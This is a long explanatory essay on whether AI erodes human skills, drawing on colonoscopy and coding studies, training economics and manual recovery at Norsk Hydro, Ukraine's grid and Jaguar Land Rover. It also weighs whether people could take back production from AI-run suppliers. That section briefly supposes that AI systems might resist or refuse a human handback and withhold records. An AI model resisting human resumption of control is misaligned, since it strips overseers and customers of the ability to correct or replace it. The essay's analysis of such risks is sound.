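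The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still steers the tube and decides what to remove.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which the date of a procedure determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it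 in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

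The centres used AI on randomly chosen dates, but the comparison with the earlier period was not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. The researchers had no figures for how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

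A loss of unaided skill alone does not easily explain the results with AI either. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with the 28.4 percent they had found without AI a few months earlier. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, but a tool meant to raise detection should have taken them above their old rate if nothing else had changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive in every examination.

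Much of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The men's rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

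*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this colonoscopy study. Two other colonoscopy studies have found no decline.

### Longer studies of the same skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp (an adenoma or other growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

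| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Of the six experienced doctors, three had improved and three had declined.

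Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If people rely on a tool while they have it but recover once it is gone, the change is more one of habit than a loss of skill. That would make it easier to return to manual work, provided people have time to readjust.

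The Norwegian trial is less reassuring than its main result suggests. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and small growths may be what the Polish doctors were missing, since their count of advanced adenomas held steady. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

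In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. From 2021 to 2023 they compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study involved 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve.

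These doctors kept doing some work without AI throughout, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. But people also improve with three more years of experience, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used it.

Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of detection skill is unlikely after a few months of AI use. A smaller or temporary decline is still possible. In all three, the doctors kept performing the procedure themselves, and AI helped with only one part of it.

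### Programmers learning something new

Never learning a skill is different from letting one lapse. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses the term "never-skilling" to describe clinicians relying on AI before they have mastered the basics. It recommends regular practice with the AI switched off.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on this kind of failure. They work at Anthropic, an AI company whose products include coding assistants. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The researchers randomly assigned half to use an AI assistant, while the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone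 wrote two pieces of code with Trio as quickly as they could, then took a quiz.

The engineers with AI scored about 50 percent on the quiz and the others about 65 percent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Press reports usually describe the AI group's score as 17 percent lower, but the blog Engineer's Codex gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the control group's score. The groups differed most on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to catch an AI system's mistakes. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be chance.

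The engineers' scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the more capable or curious ones may have been the ones who asked about concepts.

Because the engineers were randomly assigned, this study is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study, but it supports a narrower claim. The engineers spent well under an hour on the tasks and took the quiz immediately afterwards. Nobody has shown that the gap would persist over months on the job, when people return to the same library many times. The engineers were also under time pressure, which probably encouraged them to accept code they did not understand, though workplace deadlines may have the same effect.

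The Norwegian trial comes closest to a longer test of learning. Its less experienced doctors detected more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep the improvement after losing the tool. The doctors kept no significant part of it, but they did not fall below their earlier performance. The trial had no comparison group that could show whether they would have improved more over those two years by practising without AI throughout.

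### Who pays to train a beginner

Junior employees have traditionally learned by doing simple tasks for people who know more. If AI takes over those tasks, fewer people may get the chance to learn a trade. Two economic models show how this could happen even if experts remain valuable.

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), treat apprenticeship as an exchange. Beginners cannot afford to pay for years of teaching, so they work for low wages in return. The exchange is viable only if their work is worth enough to the employer to cover the cost of teaching. AI can make this harder by doing the same simple work for less, but it can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives beginners a reason to accept worse terms while they learn.

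Suppose a firm pays a trainee $40,000 a year and gives up $20,000 worth of senior employees' time to teach her. If her work is worth $65,000, the firm comes out $5,000 ahead. If AI can then do $30,000 worth of that work for almost nothing, her remaining work is worth $35,000 and the firm loses $25,000 a year. To break even, the firm would have to cut her salary to $15,000. She might gladly accept that for the sake of a well-paid career, but only if she had savings or could borrow money to live on.

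Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which beginners pick up tacit knowledge by working with experienced people. If AI lets experienced people work alone, output rises at first, but the next generation knows less and has less to pass on. This result depends on beginners having no other way to get the knowledge. Ide roughly estimates that automating entry-level work could reduce long-run American growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year.

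AI could also supply some of the missing knowledge. Ide finds that assistants that give beginners access to expert advice can make up part of the loss, but can also make it worse if beginners stop learning by doing. Shen and Tamkin's results give some support to both possibilities, since engineers who asked for explanations did well and those who handed over the work did badly.

Both models allow an employer or a government to pay for training directly. Their results depend heavily on how much of a trade people can learn only through paid work. That share is probably smaller in programming, which anyone with a laptop can practise, than in building submarines.

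### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some evidence suggests that fewer young Americans are starting out in the occupations AI affects most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers in general. This roughly matches the apprenticeship models, in which experienced people keep their jobs while beginners find it harder to get in.

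The cause is still in dispute. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Many of the most exposed jobs are in software, so young programmers would have had a hard time even without AI. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms and still found a gap. Struggling companies are therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but a firm short of money may cut its junior programmers before its other junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

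By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on Danish workers' pay or hours. Their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. The data end before the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026, and average pay and hours could hold steady even if employers hired fewer beginners. The study is therefore good evidence against a large early effect on existing workers, but weaker evidence about recruitment since.

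Even a real fall in recruitment would take a long time to reduce the number of skilled people. In a trade where careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, a permanent 19 percent cut in new entrants would leave the workforce only about 5 percent smaller after ten years. If employers stopped hiring beginners altogether, a quarter of the workforce would be gone by then, and the youngest remaining workers would have ten years' experience. The average worker would therefore look more skilled until the older ones retired.

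### Output that hides a loss of skill

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a paper from May 2026, argues that this kind of delay makes AI look like a better replacement for people than it is. The argument has five steps:

1. AI produces work that looks like a competent person's.
2. Managers conclude that it has replaced the competence as well as the work.
3. They hire fewer people and depend more on outside AI providers.
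4. Experienced staff spend more time checking, unwritten knowledge disappears and fewer beginners learn the job.
5. When many firms do this, the whole economy becomes more fragile.

Rohde calls the early mistake "masking" and the later loss "erosion". The paper, which Rohde describes as a conceptual synthesis, has no new data on either, and its charts of rising output and falling capability are only illustrative.

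The first step is fairly well supported, at least for older tools. Rohde cites studies in which AI-written code had security flaws and needed careful checking. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, so capable people can misjudge how much AI is helping them. However, METR measured speed, not loss of skill, and coding systems have improved greatly since the trial.

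Rohde supports the third step with statements from companies that AI is reducing their need for staff, press reports of weaker demand for junior programmers, and research linking AI exposure to lower demand for some tasks. Rohde accepts that the research does not isolate junior software jobs. The later steps rest mainly on analogy. American government agencies, for example, struggle to find people who can maintain old systems written in languages such as COBOL. This shortage of expertise is real, but AI did not cause it, and it does not show that AI will cause similar shortages elsewhere.

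Rohde also takes seriously the surveys and trials that have found AI improves both the speed and the quality of programmers' work, especially in well-run teams. Rohde replies, reasonably, that helping skilled people is different from replacing them. But the argument places the damage years in the future, so good results today cannot count against it. It needs a testable prediction, such as a decline in how well a firm's staff handle a fault without AI.

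AI's effect on human skill is hard to measure. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. AI may have hidden weaknesses in the students' skills, but the difference in scores may also have little to do with AI, because assignments and exams differ in format, timing and stakes. A fair test would give the same people comparable tasks with and without AI, repeatedly over several years.

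Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, makes the much broader claim that people will gradually lose the ability to think critically and make decisions as they hand decisions to machines. This too is an argument about a possible future, and studies of polyp detection or a programming library offer little support for such a general claim.

### How far the results apply to factories

The findings carry over best to factory jobs that resemble the ones in the studies. A technician who asks an AI system why a machine has stopped, then follows its instructions, is much like an engineer who lets it write the code. Inspectors who look for flaws in welds or castings do work similar to an endoscopist's. At the munitions plants Birkler's team questioned, staff had to program computer-controlled machines after a restart. People could easily fail to learn that skill if AI always did the programming.

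These findings apply less well to manual trades. The research Bailey reviewed, in which people kept skills such as cycling, seems to conflict with Bainbridge's view that operators lose their fine timing. Both may be right, since someone can still ride after years away but be too clumsy to race. A retired machinist might remember how to run a lathe but still scrap many parts before meeting a tight tolerance.

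Automation can also go further in a factory than it did in the three colonoscopy studies, where the doctors all still handled the instrument every working day. People in a fully automated factory might not touch the product for years, so they could lose far more skill than the doctors did. They would also find it harder to get back into practice, because each attempt would use up materials and time on expensive machines.

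None of these studies measured organisational forgetting, much of which David and Brachet traced to staff turnover. A test of 19 doctors who all remain in their jobs cannot measure the effect of losing experienced colleagues or a supplier.

In factories, AI may reduce the supply of skilled people without displacing anyone at first. The engineering company Siemens told the US Senate in March 2026, in testimony that Rohde cites, that industrial AI could help with a labour shortage, pointing to more than 400,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs. If AI does the work of a welder or machinist whom a firm could not find, nobody loses a job, but the firm has less reason to raise wages or train an apprentice, and it may never again hire a person for that job.

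Manufacturers could measure how much skill their workers were losing if they adopted Bainbridge's remedy and had crews run part of the process by hand at regular intervals. Managers could record how long the crews took and how much they scrapped, and compare newcomers with people who had worked there before the automation. The practice would reduce output somewhat, which is probably why Bainbridge expected some readers to find the suggestion laughable.

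## Records of factories and grids run by hand after their systems failed

Few manufacturers follow Bainbridge's advice to run their plants by hand to see whether they still can, but cyberattacks have forced some companies to try. The fullest record comes from Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company that lost its computer systems in March 2019 and published its output over the following weeks. Power crews in Ukraine switched electricity back on by hand after an attack in 2015. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, built no cars for about five weeks after an attack in 2025.

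### What kept running at Norsk Hydro

Norsk Hydro, which mines ore, smelts aluminium and makes finished parts, had about 35,000 employees and 170 plants when ransomware spread through its computers on 19 March, according to Briggs (2019) in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, an article for Microsoft. Ransomware is malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. The company disconnected its whole network, refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

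Most of the factories could keep working at first because their machines did not depend directly on the lost network. But they could not continue for long without customer lists or order books, as the company's head of information security explains in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. The company's hydroelectric stations were unaffected because Norwegian emergency rules require them to keep their systems separate.

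Two days after the cyber attack on the company, Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 21* (2019) reported normal production of energy, bauxite and alumina. The smelters were also producing normally, though with more manual work, and the rolling mills had only a few problems. But Extruded Solutions, the largest business area, was running at about half its usual capacity.

An extrusion plant makes parts such as window frames by pushing heated aluminium cylinders through a die, a steel disc with a shaped hole. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that Norsk Hydro had more than 50,000 dies and used software to show workers which one to take off the shelf. The company's finance chief said the critical problem was finding each customer's order and the recipe for making it, according to BusinessLive's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the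 crucial role of technology* (2019).

This probably explains most of the difference between the business areas. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can keep working for a while without knowing who will buy it. Extruded Solutions made parts to the designs of more than 30,000 customers, so its workers could operate a press and still not know what to make.

The table shows how output recovered, based on Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) and the updates of 28 March and 1 April. The first column covers the two regional extrusion units and the precision tubing unit. Building Systems supplies the construction industry.

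| Date | Three extrusion and tubing units | Building Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 1 April | 85% | About 60% |

The three units had reached about 90 percent by 5 April. Norsk Hydro did not explain why Building Systems took longer. Its British technical staff had to draw plans with pencils and rulers, then fax them to customers or send photos by phone. Orders that need new drawings may be harder to handle on paper than repeat orders for a standard part, but the unit's computers may also have been more badly damaged.

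By 12 April most of Norsk Hydro was producing at or near normal levels. Its *Update on cyber attack April 12* says that this took much extra effort from employees, and that billing and financial reporting were behind. The company published output figures but not hours worked, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more labour each tonne required, which would be the best measure of how well people had replaced the computers.

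The quarter's sales also suggest that the disruption was short. Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the first three months of 2019, down from 362,000 a year earlier, according to Norsk Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019). The difference is about one week's sales, and the company had already planned to sell somewhat less.

Estimates of the cost rose as the recovery went on. Norsk Hydro's *Annual report 2019* (2020) gives NOK 650 million to 750 million, and the company's October 2020 summary, *Cyber attack*, gives about NOK 800 million (roughly $90 million at 2019 exchange rates), or about half a percent of its 2019 revenue. The first full week cost NOK 300 million to 350 million, around 40 percent of the total, so how quickly plants found a workaround made a large difference to the cost.

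### Printed orders and retired workers

The cyber-attack on Norsk Hydro hardly disrupted its welded-tube plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium, because the sales manager distrusted the computer system and printed all the orders every Monday to keep in a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday, so the printouts were only a day old. In Hamburg, staff at a rolling plant had printed a list of their 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan, according to Norsk Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*.

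Other plants had to reconstruct this information. At the large extrusion plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, employees phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text message or to personal email accounts. The plant manager took old computers out of storage to print the orders, and salespeople who had nothing to sell put on safety gear and carried the sheets to the machines. Elsewhere, people searched wastepaper baskets for printouts of customer data.

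Some plants recovered by replacing their software rather than by working manually. At Tønder in Denmark, the IT staff bought a server and 25 computers and quickly wrote a new shop-floor system for four tubing plants. A plant at Magnor in Norway lost the software that ran its production line, and a similar Danish plant sent a copy on a flash drive. The staff electrician got it working, though all its text was in Danish. The output figures include plants like these, so they overstate what people could do without computers.

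Retired employees came back to help, but accounts differ on what they did. Halvor Molland, the company's communications chief, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand, and that retirees offered to show them how. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* also describes long-retired workers helping to run lines the old way, but says many lines had to stop. Briggs mentions retirees who knew the old paper system, and BloombergQuint describes pensioners at Magnor printing and sorting orders.

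These accounts could all be true of different plants. None of them gives the number of retirees or shows how many lines restarted because of the retirees' help, and Molland thought newspapers went too far in writing that pensioners had saved the company. The retirees are still important evidence that Norsk Hydro had begun to lose a skill while its factories were busy. Raytheon needed its Stinger retirees because the US had stopped ordering the missile, whereas Norsk Hydro had never stopped production.

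A retiree can teach people to run a machine by hand only if the machine still has hand controls. Molland said automation had removed "a few too many buttons" in some factories, and that the company had learned it made sense to put some manual controls back. A company that replaces a control panel can therefore lose the ability to run the machine by hand, even if everyone who knows the old method still works there.

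Most of this evidence comes from Norsk Hydro and from Microsoft, whose specialists helped with the recovery. Norsk Hydro wanted to reassure customers and investors, and it has been proud of how openly it handled the attack. But it also reported that Building Systems had nearly come to a standstill, and it postponed its first-quarter accounts to June because of the attack. Its progress reports showed that much of the recovery remained. When a Bloomberg reporter visited in September, the company was mostly back to normal, but some systems were still missing.

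### Switching the power back on in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 a cyberattack on Ukrainian electricity distributors cut off up to 225,000 customers in three service areas. It disconnected 30 substations for three hours at one distributor, Kyivoblenergo, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the cybersecurity training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The attackers also damaged software that operators needed to restore power remotely.

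Crews drove instead to the substations, where the equipment still had manual controls from Soviet times. E&E News, an American energy news service, reports that they restored power within six hours. They did this by closing circuit breakers, the large switches that connect a line to the grid. The crews needed to know which breakers to close and in what order, but they did not need customer records or separate instructions for each household.

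The Ukrainian crews also had a working grid to connect to. E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low, because the attack reached only a small share of its customers. The crews did not have to restart a grid after a complete collapse, which is much harder because operators have to bring power stations back and keep supply and demand in balance as they reconnect each area.

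Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*, a law firm's summary, notes that the operators' work remained constrained for a substantial period after power was restored. Without remote control, a company has to send someone to a substation, or keep someone there, to do switching that an operator could otherwise do from a desk. People can do this for weeks or months, but it takes far more staff.

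The utilities had not removed the old controls. A more modern grid with no way to operate its breakers on site could have been without power for longer, even with equally skilled crews.

### Jaguar Land Rover's five-week stop

Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems at the start of September 2025 to contain a cyberattack. Its factories in Britain and abroad stopped, and the company told production workers to stay at home. It began a phased restart on 8 October and said production was back to normal by mid-November.

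The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses the cost of cyber incidents, estimated that JLR lost nearly 5,000 vehicles a week of British production and that the total cost to the British economy was £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. JLR reported £196 million in exceptional costs for the quarter that ended in September, not counting lost profit on cars it could not make or sell.

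Workers at the car factory still knew how to fit a door or a seat by hand, but they had no manual fallback for coordinating the parts. A modern factory builds cars with different engines, colours and equipment one after another on the same line, and thousands of parts have to reach the right car at the right moment. Suppliers deliver many of them just before the factory needs them, and computers send the orders, track the deliveries and show workers at each station what to fit.

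An extrusion worker can work from a sheet of paper that lists the die, the alloy and the length of the part. The equivalent instructions for a car would fill many pages, and suppliers would need matching instructions at the same time. Paper replaced Norsk Hydro's order system well enough to bring most of its extrusion plants close to normal output within three weeks, but it probably could not have replaced JLR's. The Ukrainian crews had the easiest job of the three because their equipment had manual controls that they needed little information to use.

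This explanation is partly a guess, because JLR has not published details of which systems each factory lacked. The company might have been able to build a few cars a day by hand and decided it was not worth the trouble. It also had good reason to keep its systems off until investigators were sure the attackers had gone.

The companies also faced different pressures to resume. Households could not wait weeks for electricity in December, and an aluminium smelter is hard to stop safely because the metal solidifies if the cells cool, but a customer can wait a month for a car. The length of JLR's shutdown therefore does not show how quickly the company could have organised manual production if it had urgently needed to.

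### Limits of the evidence

All three outages were temporary, and everyone involved expected the old systems to return. Norsk Hydro's staff worked overtime and weekends during the six to eight weeks they were without most of their computers. Its chief information officer said such an attack would be "lethal" to a company whose employees were unwilling to do that. People will often work this way in an emergency, but a company could not run its factories like this for years without hiring many more workers.

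The companies also had a functioning economy around them. Norsk Hydro's plants bought printers, paper and computers from ordinary shops, and its customers still had copies of their own orders. Magnor got replacement software from a sister plant unaffected by the attack. Such help would be much scarcer if the same systems failed throughout an industry.

Norsk Hydro's suppliers kept working even when it paid them late. JLR's suppliers were in more danger. Some cut hours or laid off staff during the shutdown, and the British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help the company support them. The suppliers were still in business when production restarted, but the outage showed how a long halt at one manufacturer can begin to break up its supply chain.

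The published cases may also give too favourable a picture, because companies that coped well have more reason to describe their methods than those that did badly. This is why Norsk Hydro's record is unusually full.

The skills had not been out of use for long either. Ukraine's crews worked on substations as part of their jobs, and JLR's assemblers had been building cars the week before. The lapse was longest at Norsk Hydro, where the last people to run some of the machines manually had retired. They were willing to come in, and at least some of the machines still had controls they could use. None of these outages shows what would happen after several decades, when a plant might have neither the people nor the controls.

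## Whether people could resume production after AI-run suppliers

Norsk Hydro's staff ran plants by hand knowing that their computers would soon be back. Some researchers worry that AI could displace people from most kinds of work for decades, after which people might be unable to take over at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary competition could cause this displacement without any AI system trying to seize power. It warns of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government.

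### The claim of irreversible displacement

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and governments will adopt AI because it is cheaper or better than people, and because those that refuse will fall behind. Institutions now have a reason to look after people's interests because they need people to do their work. That reason would weaken as AI took over the work, leaving only voting and consumer choice to protect people. These might weaken too, as losses of economic, cultural and political influence reinforced one another.

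Most of these steps don't depend on anyone losing their skills. A welder loses her bargaining power as soon as a machine does the job for less, even if she welds as well as ever. If the machine broke down the next day, she could go back to work.

If people later want to take production back from AI, they may have lost the ability to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall as soon as people foresee AI doing the work, so training could stop before AI displaces workers. In the apprenticeship models, employers likewise stop teaching beginners whose simple tasks AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues also think people could lose their understanding of supply chains as AI runs more of them, and they argue that recovery may be impossible by then.

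In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a stricter test for permanence, under which a loss is permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their position. People can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to take the work back, along with another way of getting it done. A factory owner could check for retained expertise, fallback systems and tested transitions, which Sienicki and Sienicki say make it easier to stop relying on AI.

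Being able to resume production would not be enough to restore people's influence, because buyers might still prefer the AI-run supplier. But a country that can't do without a supplier has to accept its terms, so the ability to resume production gives a country some bargaining power even if it never uses that ability.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges another assumption in the argument, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. If progress stalled early, people would still be doing the work AI had not yet learned to do. An interruption after people had stopped practising would leave them with work they could no longer do.

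### How much production AI runs now

Software is the closest thing to an AI-run industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

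People at Anthropic still set the goals, direct the work and review the results, so the company is not fully an AI-run supplier. But some of them have stopped writing code, including one employee who had written none for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Claude also checks every proposed change for faults, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

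These figures come from Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. When press reports in 2025 said its chief executive had claimed that AI already wrote 90 percent of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the figure. The share also seems to be much lower elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30 percent in April 2025 (Fortune, 2026). A study of code on the code-sharing site GitHub found that AI wrote about 29 percent of functions from the United States in the programming language Python. Both figures are older than Anthropic's, so the gap may have narrowed.

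People should find it easier to resume producing software than most other products. The code is a written record, programmers' tools normally keep every earlier version, and it is easy to copy. The difficulty is the volume of code. If Anthropic's engineers went back to their 2024 pace, they would need two years to write what they now merge in a quarter. The actual time is probably shorter, because this estimate counts lines of code, which overstate the amount of useful work. But the engineers would also have to maintain a large body of code that nobody had written by hand.

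Factories have gone less far. 武 and 洪 (2026) write in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that more than 30 percent of larger Chinese manufacturers use AI, including firms that use it for a single task. China counts more than 56,000 "smart factories" at the basic level and only 15 at the highest.

Xinhua's reporters also describe "dark factories", which can run with the lights off because almost nobody works inside. Shenyang Machine Tool has converted three workshops, where driverless vehicles deliver parts and robot arms load the machines. The AI the reporters describe there mainly raises an alarm if it detects a fire or someone smoking. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, robots inspect and clean while staff control the process from a room two kilometres away.

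Electronics and car companies make similar claims. According to Business Today's *‘So much to learn from China!’*, Xiaomi says its Beijing phone factory has no production workers on the floor. The often-quoted 10 million phones a year is the factory's maximum capacity, not its recorded output. In Infobae's *Robots de punta a punta, así funcionan las fábricas oscuras de autos* (2026), a McKinsey consultant describes an unlit section at a plant of the Chinese electric carmaker NIO, where robots weld, paint and assemble. He said people's work had moved to designing the systems, programming, maintenance and quality control, so people are still practising skills that a restart would need.

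People also still do part of the planning. Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia want to build a factory run by AI, but Леви writes in the Russian report *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision remains with a human") that full autonomy is still a goal. In the companies' present system, an AI planner suggests ways to fit in a new order. The companies test each plan on a digital copy of the factory before a person chooses one.

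None of these plants is evidence that an AI-run supplier exists yet. Companies usually want their factories to look advanced, so they are more likely to understate the remaining human work than to exaggerate it. The rest of this section is therefore about a possible future, and its answers are mostly inferred from past restarts.

### Three ways people might have to take over

People might take production back in different circumstances. In a planned handback, they decide to resume the work while the AI systems are still running and cooperating. In a sudden outage, the AI systems stop, but the plant and its records remain intact. A cyberattack or a loss of computing power or electricity could cause this. In a refusal, the supplier can still produce but won't cooperate. Its owners may want better terms, a foreign government may have forbidden them to help, or the AI systems may resist.

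**Living veterans.** The number of surviving veterans depends mainly on how long ago people stopped doing the work, and little on the cause of the restart. But the cause does affect how well a company can draw on their experience. Before a planned handback, it could pay its last experienced workers to practise on the running line and teach newcomers there. After a sudden outage, it would have to find whoever was left and hope that they remembered enough. An uncooperative supplier could make it harder for veterans to help if they still worked for it or had signed confidentiality agreements.

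The veterans would also know the process only as it was when they left. A retired machinist could teach people to cut metal accurately, but not to run a method that AI had developed after she retired.

If the handback to people were planned, the AI supplier could leave better records than any past restart had. It could write instructions, watch people try to follow them, and rewrite the parts that confused them. It could also explain why it used a particular setting, which ordinary factory records often leave out.

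After an outage, people would have the data but nobody to explain it. An automated line might have stored years of temperatures, pressures and corrections in a form only its own software used. People might see that the system had slowed a machine every afternoon without knowing whether the cause was heat, a worn bearing or the price of electricity. The logs could still contain something human workers would have missed, such as an impurity like the one in FOGBANK, if a sensor had measured it.

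A supplier that refused to cooperate could withhold its records, leaving the customer with only what it had already obtained. The customer should therefore ask for a full copy when it signs the contract. Someone would also need to check from time to time that the copy was current and that people could follow it.

Finished products would survive a planned handback, an outage or a refusal, and people could measure them and test their own products against them. Only a planned handback would also let people watch a working line, run a human-operated line beside it, compare the two outputs and change over gradually. After an outage, people could study the stopped machines, but a refusal might keep them out of the building.

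In a planned handback from AI to people, suppliers of parts and materials could carry on as before, and at first it wouldn't matter if AI ran them too. People could take back one stage of production at a time.

A sudden outage could be much worse if the suppliers used the same AI systems as the plant. The suppliers' machines would stop on the same day as the plant's, and even an intact factory with a trained crew would soon run out of parts. Separate AI systems for suppliers, or a few months' stock of parts, would limit the damage.

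If only one firm refused to cooperate, its suppliers might welcome a new customer. They would be less helpful if they had the same owner as the firm or depended on it for most of their orders.

People could still be trained, but past restarts usually relied on workers who already had similar skills. If AI had also taken over the related trades, recruits might never have read an engineering drawing or used tools in a job. There would be time to teach these basics if the return to human production were planned, but not if the AI suppliers suddenly stopped working.

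Recruits would also have to believe the job would last. Few people would spend four years learning a trade if they expected the AI systems to return in six months. A refusal might attract more recruits, but only if the buyer promised to keep ordering from human producers after the dispute ended.

In a planned handback, the AI supplier would keep delivering while people learned, so customers would not go without. During that time, the buyer would pay for both the goods and the training. With no shortage to worry about, a government looking for savings might put off the training every year.

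An outage would make restarting production urgent but leave little time to do it. The country might also have less money for the work if AI-run firms had been earning much of its income. A supplier that refused to help could choose how much time its customers had. It could stop deliveries at once, or cut its prices until the new human producers went out of business. For those producers to survive, buyers would have to keep paying more for the human-made product, perhaps for many years.

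On these conditions, a planned handback should be easier than most past restarts, since the previous producer would be there to teach. Recovering from an outage could be easier or harder, depending on how many other firms stopped and how recently people had practised. A refusal would probably be the hardest case. Former workers at Mesquite said that even the machinery maker hired to help them withheld passwords they needed.

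### How long retraining could take

The date of a restart matters because the remaining skilled workers retire over time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a trade has 10,000 workers with 40-year careers, evenly spread by age. If employers stop taking beginners but keep the existing workers in practice until they retire, 5,000 will remain after 20 years and 250 after 39.

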